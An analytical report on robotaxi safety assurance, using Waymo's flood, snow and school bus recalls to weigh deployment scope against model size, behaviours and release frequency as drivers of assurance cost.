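On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The flood swept the car away, but nobody was hurt (The Washington Times, 2026). Waymo had carried its first public riders in the city 55 days earlier.

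The car had detected the water, so the failure was in how the software responded. According to the filing, the defect is that the car slows but does not stop for a lane that may be impassable, and this happens only on higher-speed roads. The filing gives no cause. One possible explanation is that most water on a road is harmless, and a car that stops for every puddle on a fast road risks being hit from behind.

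Depth is also hard to judge, because cameras and laser sensors mostly detect the surface. A two-tonne car with an underside of 8 square metres starts to float when the water is about 25 cm above its underside, since it then displaces two tonnes of water. If the car has 15 cm of ground clearance, it floats in water about 40 cm deep. A strong current can push it off the road in shallower water. Engineers could estimate the depth of still water from a precise map. Where the road is 40 cm lower than at the water's edge, the water is 40 cm deep. This method would be less reliable in a fast current or where the flood had washed away part of the road.

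The recall covered all 3,791 of Waymo's cars capable of driverless operation, including those with the fifth and sixth generations of its ADS. A single event in one city led to the recall of cars that had never driven in Texas.

On the day of the event, Waymo narrowed the approved scope of operation as an interim remedy. It used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude more of the conditions in which a car might meet a flooded, higher-speed road. In a statement to Transport Topics, the company described this as limiting access to faster roads where flash flooding might occur. The Safety Board decided on a recall four days later.

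Waymo's cars still had difficulty with flooded streets after the restriction, so in May the company suspended service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that the Atlanta pause came after another Waymo drove into a flooded street. Engadget calls the earlier remedy a software update, but the filing mentions only the weather controls and the maps.

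It is unclear whether Waymo has filed a final remedy. NHTSA told the company to submit an amended report describing one in a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). More than six months later, the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) still described the response as tighter weather constraints and a promise of further software safeguards. For the June freeway recall, by contrast, Waymo filed a description of new software within about two weeks.

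### Storms in San Francisco

The next serious test came on 18 November, when 2.31 inches of rain fell on downtown San Francisco, the most for that date since 1918 and almost 90% of the city's average for the whole month. Waymo had monitored the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, said at least five still got stuck on flooded streets.

Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service during a storm, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026). The suspension began at about 11 a.m. and ended the next day. One passenger told the San Francisco Chronicle that her car had stopped at a flooded intersection. Infobae reports that Waymo's remote staff tried for half an hour before moving it into the right-hand lane.

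These cars created a different problem from the one in San Antonio. Engadget describes them as blocking intersections because they were "seemingly unable (or unwilling)" to drive through water, while other drivers went around them. If they could have driven through but stopped anyway, the caution that would have saved the San Antonio car may have made them an obstacle. Setting the software to stop for shallower water will keep some cars out of floods but leave more of them standing in the road. Waymo therefore has to test, in heavy rain, both how often its cars enter deep water and how often they block a street that others can use.

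Waymo acted earlier when another storm approached, suspending Bay Area service from 4 a.m. on 23 November. It did so because of the forecast, exceptionally high tides and official advice to avoid unnecessary travel, according to WSB Radio's *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Pausing before the rain arrives keeps cars from getting caught in floodwater, but the company loses service even if the streets stay passable.

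### Why snow needs its own evidence

Waymo first excluded snow, as in its California ODD, and tested in it over several winters. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes snow as a range of conditions, in the air from a light dusting to a whiteout and on the ground from full cover to icy patches. These conditions affect almost every part of the driving task.

| What changes | What it does to the driving |
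|---|---|
| Snow or slush on the sensors | Shortens or blocks the car's view |
| Falling snow | Scatters laser light and can hide objects |
| Covered road markings | Forces the car to work out the lanes from maps, kerbs and traffic |
| Snow piled at the roadside | Narrows the road and hides pedestrians |
| Less grip | Lengthens stops and lowers the safe speed in turns |
| Other drivers | Follow wheel tracks instead of lanes, or slide through junctions |

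Waymo's newer cars have heating elements and an automatic cleaning system for the sensors. The company says its software can distinguish between snow, slush, ice and ordinary road surface, and that the car adjusts its speed, acceleration and braking when it detects less traction. Cars also share information about conditions with the rest of the fleet in the city. This should help warn a car about an icy bridge that another car has recently crossed, but the first car to reach the ice gets no such warning.

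The loss of grip affects turning as well as braking. If *μ* is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *r* is the radius of a turn, the highest speed at which the car can hold the turn is

*v* = √(*μgr*)

For a turn with a 15-metre radius, this gives 24 mph on dry asphalt (*μ* = 0.8), 12 mph on packed snow (0.2) and 9 mph on ice (0.1). The values of *μ* are illustrative, and real surfaces vary widely. A car that mistakes ice for packed snow and takes the turn at 12 mph will slide wide.

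Ice may also prevent the car from falling back to a stable stop. With a friction coefficient of 0.1, a parked car will slide down any slope steeper than 10%, even with all four wheels locked. On a hilly route, a developer would have to show that the car can avoid such slopes or reach a flatter place before it stops.

### Winter testing and the calendar

By October 2025, Waymo had driven "tens of thousands of miles" in snow in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada, and more than 100 million miles without a human driver in all conditions. If the snow total were 50,000 miles with no serious error, the company could claim with 95% confidence that such errors happen less than once in about 17,000 miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated a requirement of 1.6 million failure-free miles for reported crashes, which is 32 times the assumed snow total.

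The company adds to these miles on closed courses, where engineers can make a car lose traction on ice without endangering anyone, and in simulation, which continues after the snow has melted. One simulated scene puts the car on a snowy Bourbon Street in New Orleans, where snow is so rare that simulation is the only practical way to test it.

A company may have little time for local winter testing before it launches in a city, as Waymo did in Denver. Its cars had been on Denver's streets since September 2025, according to Chuang (2026), in *Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon"*. They began carrying public riders in September 2026, so Waymo had one winter of evidence from those streets before the launch. CBS News' *Waymo begins offering rides in Denver* calls the city an important testing ground because of its winters.

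On 23 November, the Los Angeles Times reported that Waymo was still testing its vehicles in snow and winter conditions, which suggests that it had not yet approved driverless rides in snow, even in Denver. In KUNC's *Waymo has arrived in Denver* (2026), Scott Moura, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, says "we'll see" about whether the cars will be safe there in bad weather and around roadworks.

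Seasons slow this work because testers may have to wait a year to repeat a failed test. Suppose Denver has snow on the road 30 days a year, and 20 cars each drive 100 miles a day there. The cars would need a whole winter to collect 60,000 snow miles, the distance used in the earlier example of testing for a driving error. In ordinary weather, they would cover that distance in a month.

If the error appeared in February and engineers needed until April to correct it, the cars could not restart the test until the following winter. A design that needed three attempts would take three winters. With 100 cars, each attempt would take six snowy days, so the company might fit several into one winter if its engineers worked quickly. It could also send cars to colder places or to the southern hemisphere, but it would still need some evidence from Denver's streets, ploughs and drivers.

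### School buses in Austin

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children, and Waymo knew the rule before it launched in Austin. Its cars generally stopped or began to stop. But some then drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

The fault came from two parts of the software that had previously worked together acceptably. Waymo designs its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including public and school buses. On 20 August 2025, it produced a software release with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. With that release, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path.

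| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Date of the release that introduced the fault |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the release broadly |
| 22 September | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph for a bus, then continues |
| October | Engineers investigate an increased rate of such events and find the cause |
| 30 October | Field Safety Committee approves a correction outside the normal release schedule |
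| 5–17 November | Cars receive the correction |
| 2 December | Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 cars |

Field monitoring found the first known event, which did not lead to a police citation. The last car received the correction 56 days later. Waymo reported no collisions from the fault and noted that the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. Its Safety Board also considered how often human drivers pass school buses improperly, but still decided on a recall.

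On 24 November, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, wrote to Waymo about a complaint from Austin's school district. According to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), the district listed 19 incidents it had documented and wanted Waymo to stop operating when children were travelling to and from school. Topka asked whether the company had done so, whether it had developed a software fix, and whether it planned a recall.

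The recall filing mentions only 12 citations, all between 25 September and 14 November. That total is not directly comparable with the number of documented incidents, because an incident may not lead to a citation, and Waymo included only citations it had linked to this fault.

The filing does not show whether violations continued after the correction. The last citation it lists dates from the period when Waymo was updating its cars, and the filing does not include whether that car already had the new software. It would also omit any later incident if police had not issued a citation or if the car had passed the bus for another reason.

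### Why knowing the rule was not enough

A traffic rule specifies what the car must do, but few of the situations in which it might fail. A tester could park a bus on a closed course, switch on its red lights and confirm that the car stops. But the test could reveal Waymo's fault only if the car also decided that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. That decision could depend on the width of the street, the position of the bus or how long the children took to board.

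A small test can easily miss an error of this kind. Suppose a car sets off too early in one of every 300 encounters with a stopped school bus. A test of 30 staged encounters has about a 90% chance of missing the error. A fleet that meets 200 stopped buses every school day would make the error about twice every three school days, often enough for monitoring to detect it or a school district to notice.

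The school calendar may have contributed to the problem. Most American schools close for the summer, so a release dated 20 August probably had much of its road testing when few school buses were running. Waymo doesn't say whether this was a factor. If it was, school buses pose the same difficulty as snow, because evidence about them can be gathered only in part of the year. Waymo could reduce this difficulty by testing each summer release on replayed recordings of school bus encounters from the spring.

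The evidence also had to come from the current software. Austin's streets and traffic law had not changed, and the feature for priority vehicles existed before August. Thousands of correct stops with an earlier release would have given Waymo little reason to expect the new failures.

### Better software or a narrower domain

| | Flood water | Snow and ice | School buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known before launch | Flash floods occur in Texas | Denver has snow every winter | Cars must stay stopped |
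| How the gap came to light | A car drove into a flood | Waymo treated snow as a separate problem from the start | Monitoring, citations and a school district's complaint |
| Main response | Narrower scope the same day, with software to follow | Continued testing, apparently with snow left out of the service | New software within eight weeks |

In the school bus case, Waymo had identified a specific cause and could correct it directly. It could also have narrowed the ODD, as the Austin district asked. Keeping the cars off the roads for four hours on each of 180 school days would have removed 720 hours of service a year, or about 8% of the total. The share of revenue lost would probably have been larger, since those hours include much of the commute.

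Narrowing the operating conditions was the quicker response to the flood, because a company can close a road on its own map within hours, whereas new driving software needs testing before it reaches the fleet. A company may also avoid the most expensive part of its test programme by excluding a rare condition, such as one found on 2% of its miles.

But that 2% can be worth much more than its share of the miles. Waymo says people need reliable transport most in winter. Philip Koopman made a similar point about freeways in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). Without freeways, robotaxis lose much of their airport business, which he calls "a huge fraction of the value they can unlock". A service that often closes in bad weather may also lose customers on clear days, because people who need dependable transport will keep their own cars.

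### Finding the boundary in time

Narrowing the ODD also creates assurance work, because the company must show that its cars stay inside it. This is easy when the limit is a type of road and much harder when it is flood water, which can cover one street within minutes and leave the next one dry. If a typical trip takes 20 minutes and the drive back to a depot takes another 20, the company needs about 40 minutes' warning to clear the streets without abandoning a passenger. Waymo's cars in San Francisco got stuck even though the company had been watching the storm for hours.

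To show with 95% confidence that its weather controls catch at least 95% of dangerous flood days, Waymo would need 59 such days without a miss. If each city had five a year, that would take almost 12 years in one city or a little over a year in ten. The company could probably do this much faster by checking its rules against old forecasts and flood records, which requires no driving. But those records would not show how quickly its cars could leave the streets.

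A company can catch more floods by setting a lower threshold for pausing service, but it will also have more false alarms. If it suspended service on 20 days a year to avoid five days of flooding, it would lose 15 days, about 4% of the year, to weather that its cars could have handled. Avoiding only low-lying roads would disrupt service less, but a car could still meet water on a street that nobody had expected to flood.

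As with the freeway ban, narrowing the ODD also makes it slower to collect the evidence for widening it again. This may not matter much for deep water, because people should not drive through it either, and a robotaxi only has to recognise it and keep out. But a company that wants to offer a dependable winter service in Denver or Detroit will eventually need its cars to drive in snow.

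## Whether deployment scope is the main cost driver for learned systems

Freeways, floods and snow each added assurance work because they added operating conditions. The school bus recall added work without adding conditions, since Waymo's cars began passing stopped buses after a software release, on streets where they were already approved to drive. Scope is therefore not the only driver of cost. Whether it is the main one depends on how its effect compares with those of model size, the number of behaviours and the frequency of releases. Robotaxi companies don't publish what they spend on assurance, so the comparison has to rely on indirect evidence and on reasoning about how each factor works.

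### Model size

If larger models take more effort to assure simply because of their size, safety standards might be expected to place more requirements on them. Two documents deal specifically with machine learning. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies to AI in road vehicles and covers safety requirements, training data, testing, safety analysis and measures during operation. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, has six stages: scoping the assurance, setting safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it.

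Neither document appears to tie any duty to the number of parameters, the adjustable values a network learns in training, and neither does UL 4600. AMLAS starts from the system's operating environment, so a wider ODD can change the requirements for every later stage. Doubling a model's parameters might leave the requirements and tests unchanged.

The mileage formula has no term for model size either, so the required distance is the same whether the software has a million parameters or a billion. But a better model is more likely to pass. In a test that allows no failures and is set at 95% confidence, a car whose true failure rate is a third of the limit has a 37% chance of passing, compared with 74% for a car at a tenth of the limit. If larger models drive better, they could reduce the cost of failed tests, but each test would be just as long.

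The main drawback of a large model is that engineers can no longer check its parts separately. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that early developers used separate modules to detect pedestrians, track cars and read traffic lights, but this approach became impossible to maintain at scale. The company now prefers fewer, larger models. Suppose an ODD has 20 conditions and the traffic light module matters in four of them. Engineers who retrain that module might have to retest only those four, provided the change does not affect the other 16 through other modules. If they retrain one large model, its behaviour could change in all 20.

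Waymo adds a separate onboard validation layer, which checks whether each trajectory from the driving software obeys physical constraints and traffic laws. Engineers can test this layer on its own. But it is also based on AI, and it can enforce a lane closure only if the car has recognised that the lane is closed, so engineers need separate evidence that the layer works in each new operating condition.

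The largest model a company trains may not be the one in the car. Waymo, for example, uses large "teacher" models to train smaller "student" models that run efficiently on the onboard computer. The safety evidence has to cover the student model, so a company could make its teacher ten times larger without enlarging the software it must test.

### Whether larger models need fewer local fixes

A larger model could still reduce assurance costs if it coped better with unfamiliar places. The most detailed evidence on model size comes from *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), in which Waymo researchers trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters to predict the movements of Waymo's car and the road users around it. The data came from 447,000 hours of driving by safety drivers in cities including San Francisco, Phoenix and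 Los Angeles.

The model size and number of training examples that together gave the lowest prediction error for a given amount of training computation, *C*, grew in proportion to *C*^0.63 and *C*^0.44 respectively. Ten times the computation therefore calls for a model about 4.3 times as large and about 2.8 times as many examples.

The researchers then adapted the models to drive in simulation. Each scenario lasted 30 seconds, and a model failed if it caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures fell as training computation rose, along a curve of the form

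η = *aC*^*b* + *K*

where η is the number of failures, *b* is negative, and *K* is a floor that more computation does not remove. If *K* were 30% of today's failures, even unlimited computation could remove only the other 70%. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that the floors in their results come mainly from limited data, overlap between training examples and the basic description of each scene that the models received.

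These results are good evidence that larger models drive better in simulation when they also have more data. They do not show whether a larger model would need fewer local fixes in Denver, because the study did not test on a city excluded from the training data. The definition of failure also covers both safety and driving style, so a model that matches human pace more closely can record fewer failures without causing fewer collisions.

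Increasing the model's size also makes simulation more expensive. At each of the 300 steps in a scenario, the model generates 128 possible trajectories and selects one, or 38,400 trajectories in 30 seconds of driving. A larger model needs more computation for each trajectory, which raises the computing bill but not the hours engineers spend on safety arguments.

*Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) describes a more direct test of driving in unfamiliar places, in which the British developer Wayve took one model to 90 cities in 90 days without retraining it or using high-definition maps. Wayve's test fleet had never driven in 62% of the cities before, and the company had no earlier data of any kind from 14%, or about 13 cities. People supervised the driving, which totaled more than 10,000 hours, or about 111 hours per city.

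This is impressive driving but weak evidence of safety. Wayve's written account omits how often the supervisors intervened. Even if the driving had met some fixed standard in all 13 entirely new cities, that would show with 95% confidence only that it would fail the standard in fewer than about 21% of such cities. According to Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, Wayve later claimed to have driven in more than 500 cities in Europe, North America and Japan. That record could be much stronger evidence if Wayve published the standard and the result for each city.

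Wayve has also reported quick gains from local data. Its model, trained only on British roads, performed poorly when it first drove in the United States. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* reports that training on 100 hours of American data made it five times better and that a further 400 hours "led to a 40X improvement". The magazine describes the result as comparable to the model's performance in Britain, but Autonomous Vehicle International says it only approached that level. In Japan, a month of local data doubled the company's internal performance measure, according to UKTN (2025).

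Multiples like these are hard to interpret without a baseline. If supervisors initially had to intervene once a mile, a fortyfold improvement would mean intervening once every 40 miles, which is still far too often to remove them.

The German result bears most directly on the cost of expansion. Before any training on German roads, the model performed three times better there than it had at first in the United States. Wayve attributes this to more diverse training data. That is plausible, but the model had also already learned to drive on the right in the United States, as it needed to do in Germany. A country with left-hand traffic and very different junctions would be a harder test of whether each new market is easier than the last.

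Learning to drive somewhere takes far less data than showing that the driving is safe. At 25 mph, Wayve's 500 hours of American driving amount to 12,500 miles, less than 1% of the 1.6 million failure-free miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed to demonstrate safety in terms of reported crashes. Even if better models removed the need for local training, a developer would still need most of the local safety evidence.

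Generalisation could reduce that burden by giving assessors a better reason to count evidence from elsewhere. In the example by Zhao and colleagues, an assessor who was 99% rather than 80% confident that the vehicle would perform no worse in City B than in City A needed far fewer miles in City B. Good results in many unseen cities, measured against the same standard, might justify the higher confidence. Wayve's tests are suitably designed to provide this evidence, but the company has not published the results needed.

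### What simulated tests can hide

Reports that a learned system generalises need checking against how the test is scored. *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026) describes a system whose driving component was trained in one simulated town and then drove in two others. In one of them it completed 94% of its routes on average, compared with 31% for an older system. But it committed more infractions, and its penalty factor, which starts at 1 and falls with each infraction, was 0.29, against 0.38 for the older system.

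On longer routes, the new system completed 85% and the old one 13%, but the new one scored lower overall because collisions and red-light violations cut its penalty factor to 0.04. Each result comes from a single run, and the perception component had already trained on every town. A company that counted only completed routes would judge the new system ready for new places, but a safety assessor would see only that it had driven far enough to have collisions and run red lights.

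A driving system may not need to detect traffic to score highly on a benchmark. Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, replaced a driving model's camera input with information stored from earlier drives within 20 metres of the same spot. The model still received the car's speed, acceleration and navigation command, but no input showing which vehicles or pedestrians were currently present. They tested it on NAVSIM, a benchmark that uses recorded drives to score planned four-second paths.

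| Information available to the model | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|
| Cameras and the car's own motion | 93.7 |
| Memories of the place and the car's own motion | 91.1 |
| The car's own motion only | 72.9 |

The model did well partly by driving cautiously, especially where traffic was usually dense. If the car was already braking for a red light, it could also keep braking without seeing the light. The same substitution reduced performance much more on Bench2Drive and RealEngine, two benchmarks in which the model's actions affect what happens next. Löwens and colleagues conclude that a high NAVSIM score is poor evidence of perception, not that perception is unnecessary.

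A larger model that scores better on a benchmark might not react better to other road users. If knowledge of the road layout is enough for much ordinary driving, a good map can give a developer entering a new city much of the information that differs between similar cities. That may help explain why Waymo's city launches became quicker while closed freeway lanes continued to cause failures.

### Counting behaviours apart from conditions

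Counting behaviours by listing manoeuvres, such as merging, turning across traffic and driving through a construction zone, quickly becomes arbitrary, because one manoeuvre can require different behaviours in different places. In a construction zone on a 25 mph street, the car can slow to walking pace while it works out where the cones lead. On a 65 mph freeway, it has to recognise the closure from much further away and find a gap in the next lane before its own lane ends. If road crews have moved traffic onto the opposite carriageway, the car must follow cones across painted lines that it would normally obey.

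*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster et al., 2026) describes an ODD as a space with a dimension for each parameter and relations between those parameters. A car's minimum turning radius, for example, depends on its speed. A scenario occupies part of this space, so driving at night in the rain covers the hours from 6 p.m. to 6 a.m. and all rainfall above zero. In these terms, "drive through a construction zone" specifies a test only once someone adds the speeds, layouts and weather from the ODD.

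Christensen and colleagues also propose a mathematical test in which two ODDs are similar if they generate the same set of outputs. They acknowledge that it leaves out how often each output occurs and how much it matters for safety. Construction zones on streets and freeways might therefore count as similar if both call for the same range of steering and braking. An assessor could not accept that, since a wrong output at 65 mph is far more likely to kill someone than one at street speed.

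For assurance, a better test of whether two tasks count as one behaviour is whether evidence from one applies to the other. If good results in street construction zones make good results on freeways much more likely, an assessor can treat the two as one behaviour. Waymo's repeated entries into closed freeway lanes suggest that there are at least two behaviours. But under this test, the number of behaviours grows each time a new condition makes old evidence unreliable, so the count depends on scope.

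Developers can add some behaviours without widening the ODD. Training a car to make way for priority vehicles, for example, need not add any road or weather to it. If each behaviour needs a test in each condition, 20 behaviours and 40 conditions require 800 tests. Adding a behaviour would then require 40 more tests, compared with 20 more for adding a condition.

Adding one new behaviour can take more work than adding one new condition. Established robotaxi companies probably add conditions and places more often than basic manoeuvres, because their cars can already turn, merge and park. For a younger company still training its cars to do these things, new behaviours could create more work than new conditions and places.

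### Frequency of releases

Retraining can change a network's behaviour anywhere in the ODD, including in conditions where the engineers were not trying to improve it. In the extreme case, known as catastrophic forgetting, a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. Each release therefore needs regression checks for anything an earlier version did better.

The school bus fault is a clear public example of a regression. It arose between two separate parts of the software, so regressions are not limited to systems built as one large network.

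Tesla has automated much of its search for such errors. *Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) explains that new software first runs in "shadow mode" in customers' cars, where it makes predictions without controlling the vehicle. More than 200 triggers detect possible errors, such as a wrong prediction of another vehicle's speed. Tesla labels the recordings automatically and uses them to update its training data and its library of tests. It then retrains the network, evaluates it and runs those tests on it before returning it to shadow mode.

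A growing library makes a later version less likely to repeat a known mistake, but it is less useful against a new mistake that no trigger covers. Ullrich and colleagues also note that Tesla had published no safety argument for moving software from shadow mode to actual driving, the step that matters most for a car without a supervisor.

Waymo uses an AI "Critic" to look for poor driving in the millions of miles its cars cover each week and in tens of billions of simulated miles, so that engineers can concentrate on the hardest cases. Favarò and colleagues describe another aid, a "hillclimbing report" that compares frequently measured indicators between releases and helps confirm that a change had its intended effect.

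Waymo's reviewers use data from previous releases if those releases remain relevant to the new one's behaviour, and how much they rely on it can depend on how much the software has changed. This is a compromise between discarding all earlier validation, as a literal reading of the survey by Ullrich and colleagues would require, and counting the old release's record in full, which would have hidden the school bus fault.

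Each check takes less work when it is automated, but people still have to investigate the results. A company that compares ten releases a year with their predecessors in each of 20 conditions makes 200 comparisons. If 5% of them produce a false alarm, engineers will investigate ten false alarms a year. With 50 conditions, they will investigate 25. They could require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but they would then miss more real regressions or need more test data in every condition.

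Developers must also show that the automated checks work in each new condition. A Critic that can detect an illegal pass of a school bus may not detect an entry into a closed freeway lane. Developers have to test it on freeway closures before relying on it there, and again after retraining it.

### An illustrative cost model

A calculation with invented figures shows how scope and releases together affect cost. Suppose a company spends 100 units a year on fixed costs such as safety staff and tools, 10 on each new condition, and 1 on checking each condition at each release. It adds ten conditions and makes ten releases a year.

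| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions in the ODD | 10 | 20 |
| Fixed cost | 100 | 100 |
| New conditions | 100 | 100 |
| Regression checks | 100 | 200 |
| Total | 300 | 400 |

The company expands by the same amount and makes the same number of releases in both years, but its costs rise by a third because it must check the old conditions as well as the new ones. Regression checks grow from a third of the total cost to half.

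If the company added no conditions in year two, it would save 200 units: 100 on the initial work and 100 on regression checks. If it halved the number of releases instead, it would save 100. Scope therefore has the larger effect, but that ranking depends on the cost of each release. The next table varies only that cost.

| Cost of checking one release | Total in year two | Saved by adding no conditions | Saved by halving releases |
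|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per condition | 400 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.1 per condition | 220 | 110 | 10 |
| 1 per pair of conditions | 2,100 | 1,550 | 950 |
| 30, whatever the ODD | 500 | 100 | 150 |

Cheap automated checks make releases a much less important cost driver. Checking every pair of conditions makes both scope and releases far more expensive, because going from ten conditions to 20 raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190.

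The ranking reverses in the last row, where each release has a flat cost. This could happen if the main expense were a full review by senior staff or a set of simulations that the company reruns in full for each release. Some of the cost of Waymo's readiness review is probably flat.

The ranking can also reverse over time. Under the original assumptions, the ODD has 50 conditions in year five and the total is 700 units. Adding no conditions that year would save 200 units, while halving the releases would save 250. Each new condition matters less as the ODD grows, but every release has to cover all the conditions in it.

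The calculation leaves out the safety risk of releasing less often. A company that waits longer between releases leaves known faults on the road longer, unless it issues special corrections, as Waymo did for faults involving school buses. Each release would also contain more changes, so engineers might find it harder to identify which change caused a regression.

### Required risk level and fleet mileage

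The permitted level of risk can change the amount of testing needed as much as the ODD does. Showing that a car's death rate is a tenth of the human rate takes as many failure-free miles as showing human-level safety separately in ten non-overlapping conditions. If a regulator made the permitted death rate ten times lower, a developer could need ten times as much testing even with the same ODD.

Higher fleet mileage can make the per-mile safety target stricter. If a company wants its expected number of severe crashes per year to stay constant while its mileage grows tenfold, it must reduce the rate per mile to a tenth and produce ten times as much failure-free mileage as evidence.

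More driving also creates work after launch. If a fleet has one event worth reviewing every 10,000 miles, and each takes a person 15 minutes, a fleet that drives 5 million miles a week needs 125 hours of review a week. At 50 million miles it needs 1,250 hours, unless automated screening removes most of the events. A larger fleet also collects evidence faster. At 5 million miles a week, the 275 million miles for the fatality claim would take 55 weeks, but passengers and other road users would bear the risk during that time.

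### Weighing scope against the other drivers

Scope is arguably the main cost driver because most of the other costs depend on it. Developers must check each new release and test each new behaviour in every operating condition, and a stricter risk target applies to every separate safety claim. A company that removes freeways from its ODD can reduce all three costs, while halving the number of parameters in its network may save only computing time.

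Waymo's experience is broadly consistent with this. It took much longer to expand to freeways than to its recent cities, and its vehicles still failed repeatedly on freeways. Its flood recall covered two generations of its ADS, so newer hardware and software had not eliminated the difficulty with flooding.

But the same reasoning also weakens the case for scope as the main cost driver. If regression work is the number of conditions multiplied by the number of releases, halving either one halves the work, and neither is more fundamental. A company that never changed its software would pay for initial tests in each condition only once, and testing costs recur because companies release new versions.

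Differences between companies also weaken the case that deployment scope is the main cost driver. Motional took far longer than Waymo to launch on much the same streets in Las Vegas, so the system's maturity and the company's resources mattered more there than the streets. Two developers with identical operational design domains could also set very different risk targets.

Deployment scope combines the ODD, the places served and the miles driven, so evidence that any one of these raises costs seems to support the claim that scope as a whole is the main driver, even though their effects may differ. Serving ten more cities with familiar conditions could add less engineering work than handling one winter of snow, while driving ten times the miles might mostly add monitoring. A company needs to know which of the three it is paying for when it plans its budget.

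A service that expands from dry suburbs to freeways and snowy cities may multiply its operating conditions many times, while its number of releases per year probably changes much less. Scope is therefore a more likely explanation than release frequency for rising costs within one established company, but it is a weaker explanation for why one company spends more than another.

Better generalisation could change this balance. If evidence from familiar conditions reliably applied to new ones, each addition to the ODD would cost less to assure, and fixed costs and release reviews would make up more of the total. Wayve's results suggest that the cost of training for a new place is already falling, but they don't show that assurance costs are falling too.

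Companies could measure the difference by logging staff hours and test miles for each release, then comparing releases that widened the ODD with those that changed only the software. Releases often do both, so the clearest evidence would come from adding a condition to the ODD without retraining the model.

### Comparison with general-purpose AI

In their paper on the V-model, Ullrich and colleagues compare Tesla's process with the development of general-purpose AI. They report that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, uses a similar loop of collecting data, updating the model, and evaluating and testing the new version before deployment. Developers can also filter undesirable material out of the training data to prevent unacceptable outputs. General-purpose AI therefore involves much the same recurring work of checking each release.

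The cost of each new condition has no clear equivalent for general-purpose models. A robotaxi developer can list the roads and weather in the ODD, check a release against them, and stop operating in any that cause trouble. Developers release general-purpose models without a bounded domain like this, so they have no agreed list of conditions to count.

Evidence on model size from language models does not transfer easily to driving either. Baniodeh and colleagues found that, for the same training computation, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model. They suggest that driving depends less on stored knowledge and more on spatial reasoning, and that driving models need more data to learn uncommon situations. A robotaxi developer may therefore gain more from recordings of rare road conditions than from models as large as those used for language.
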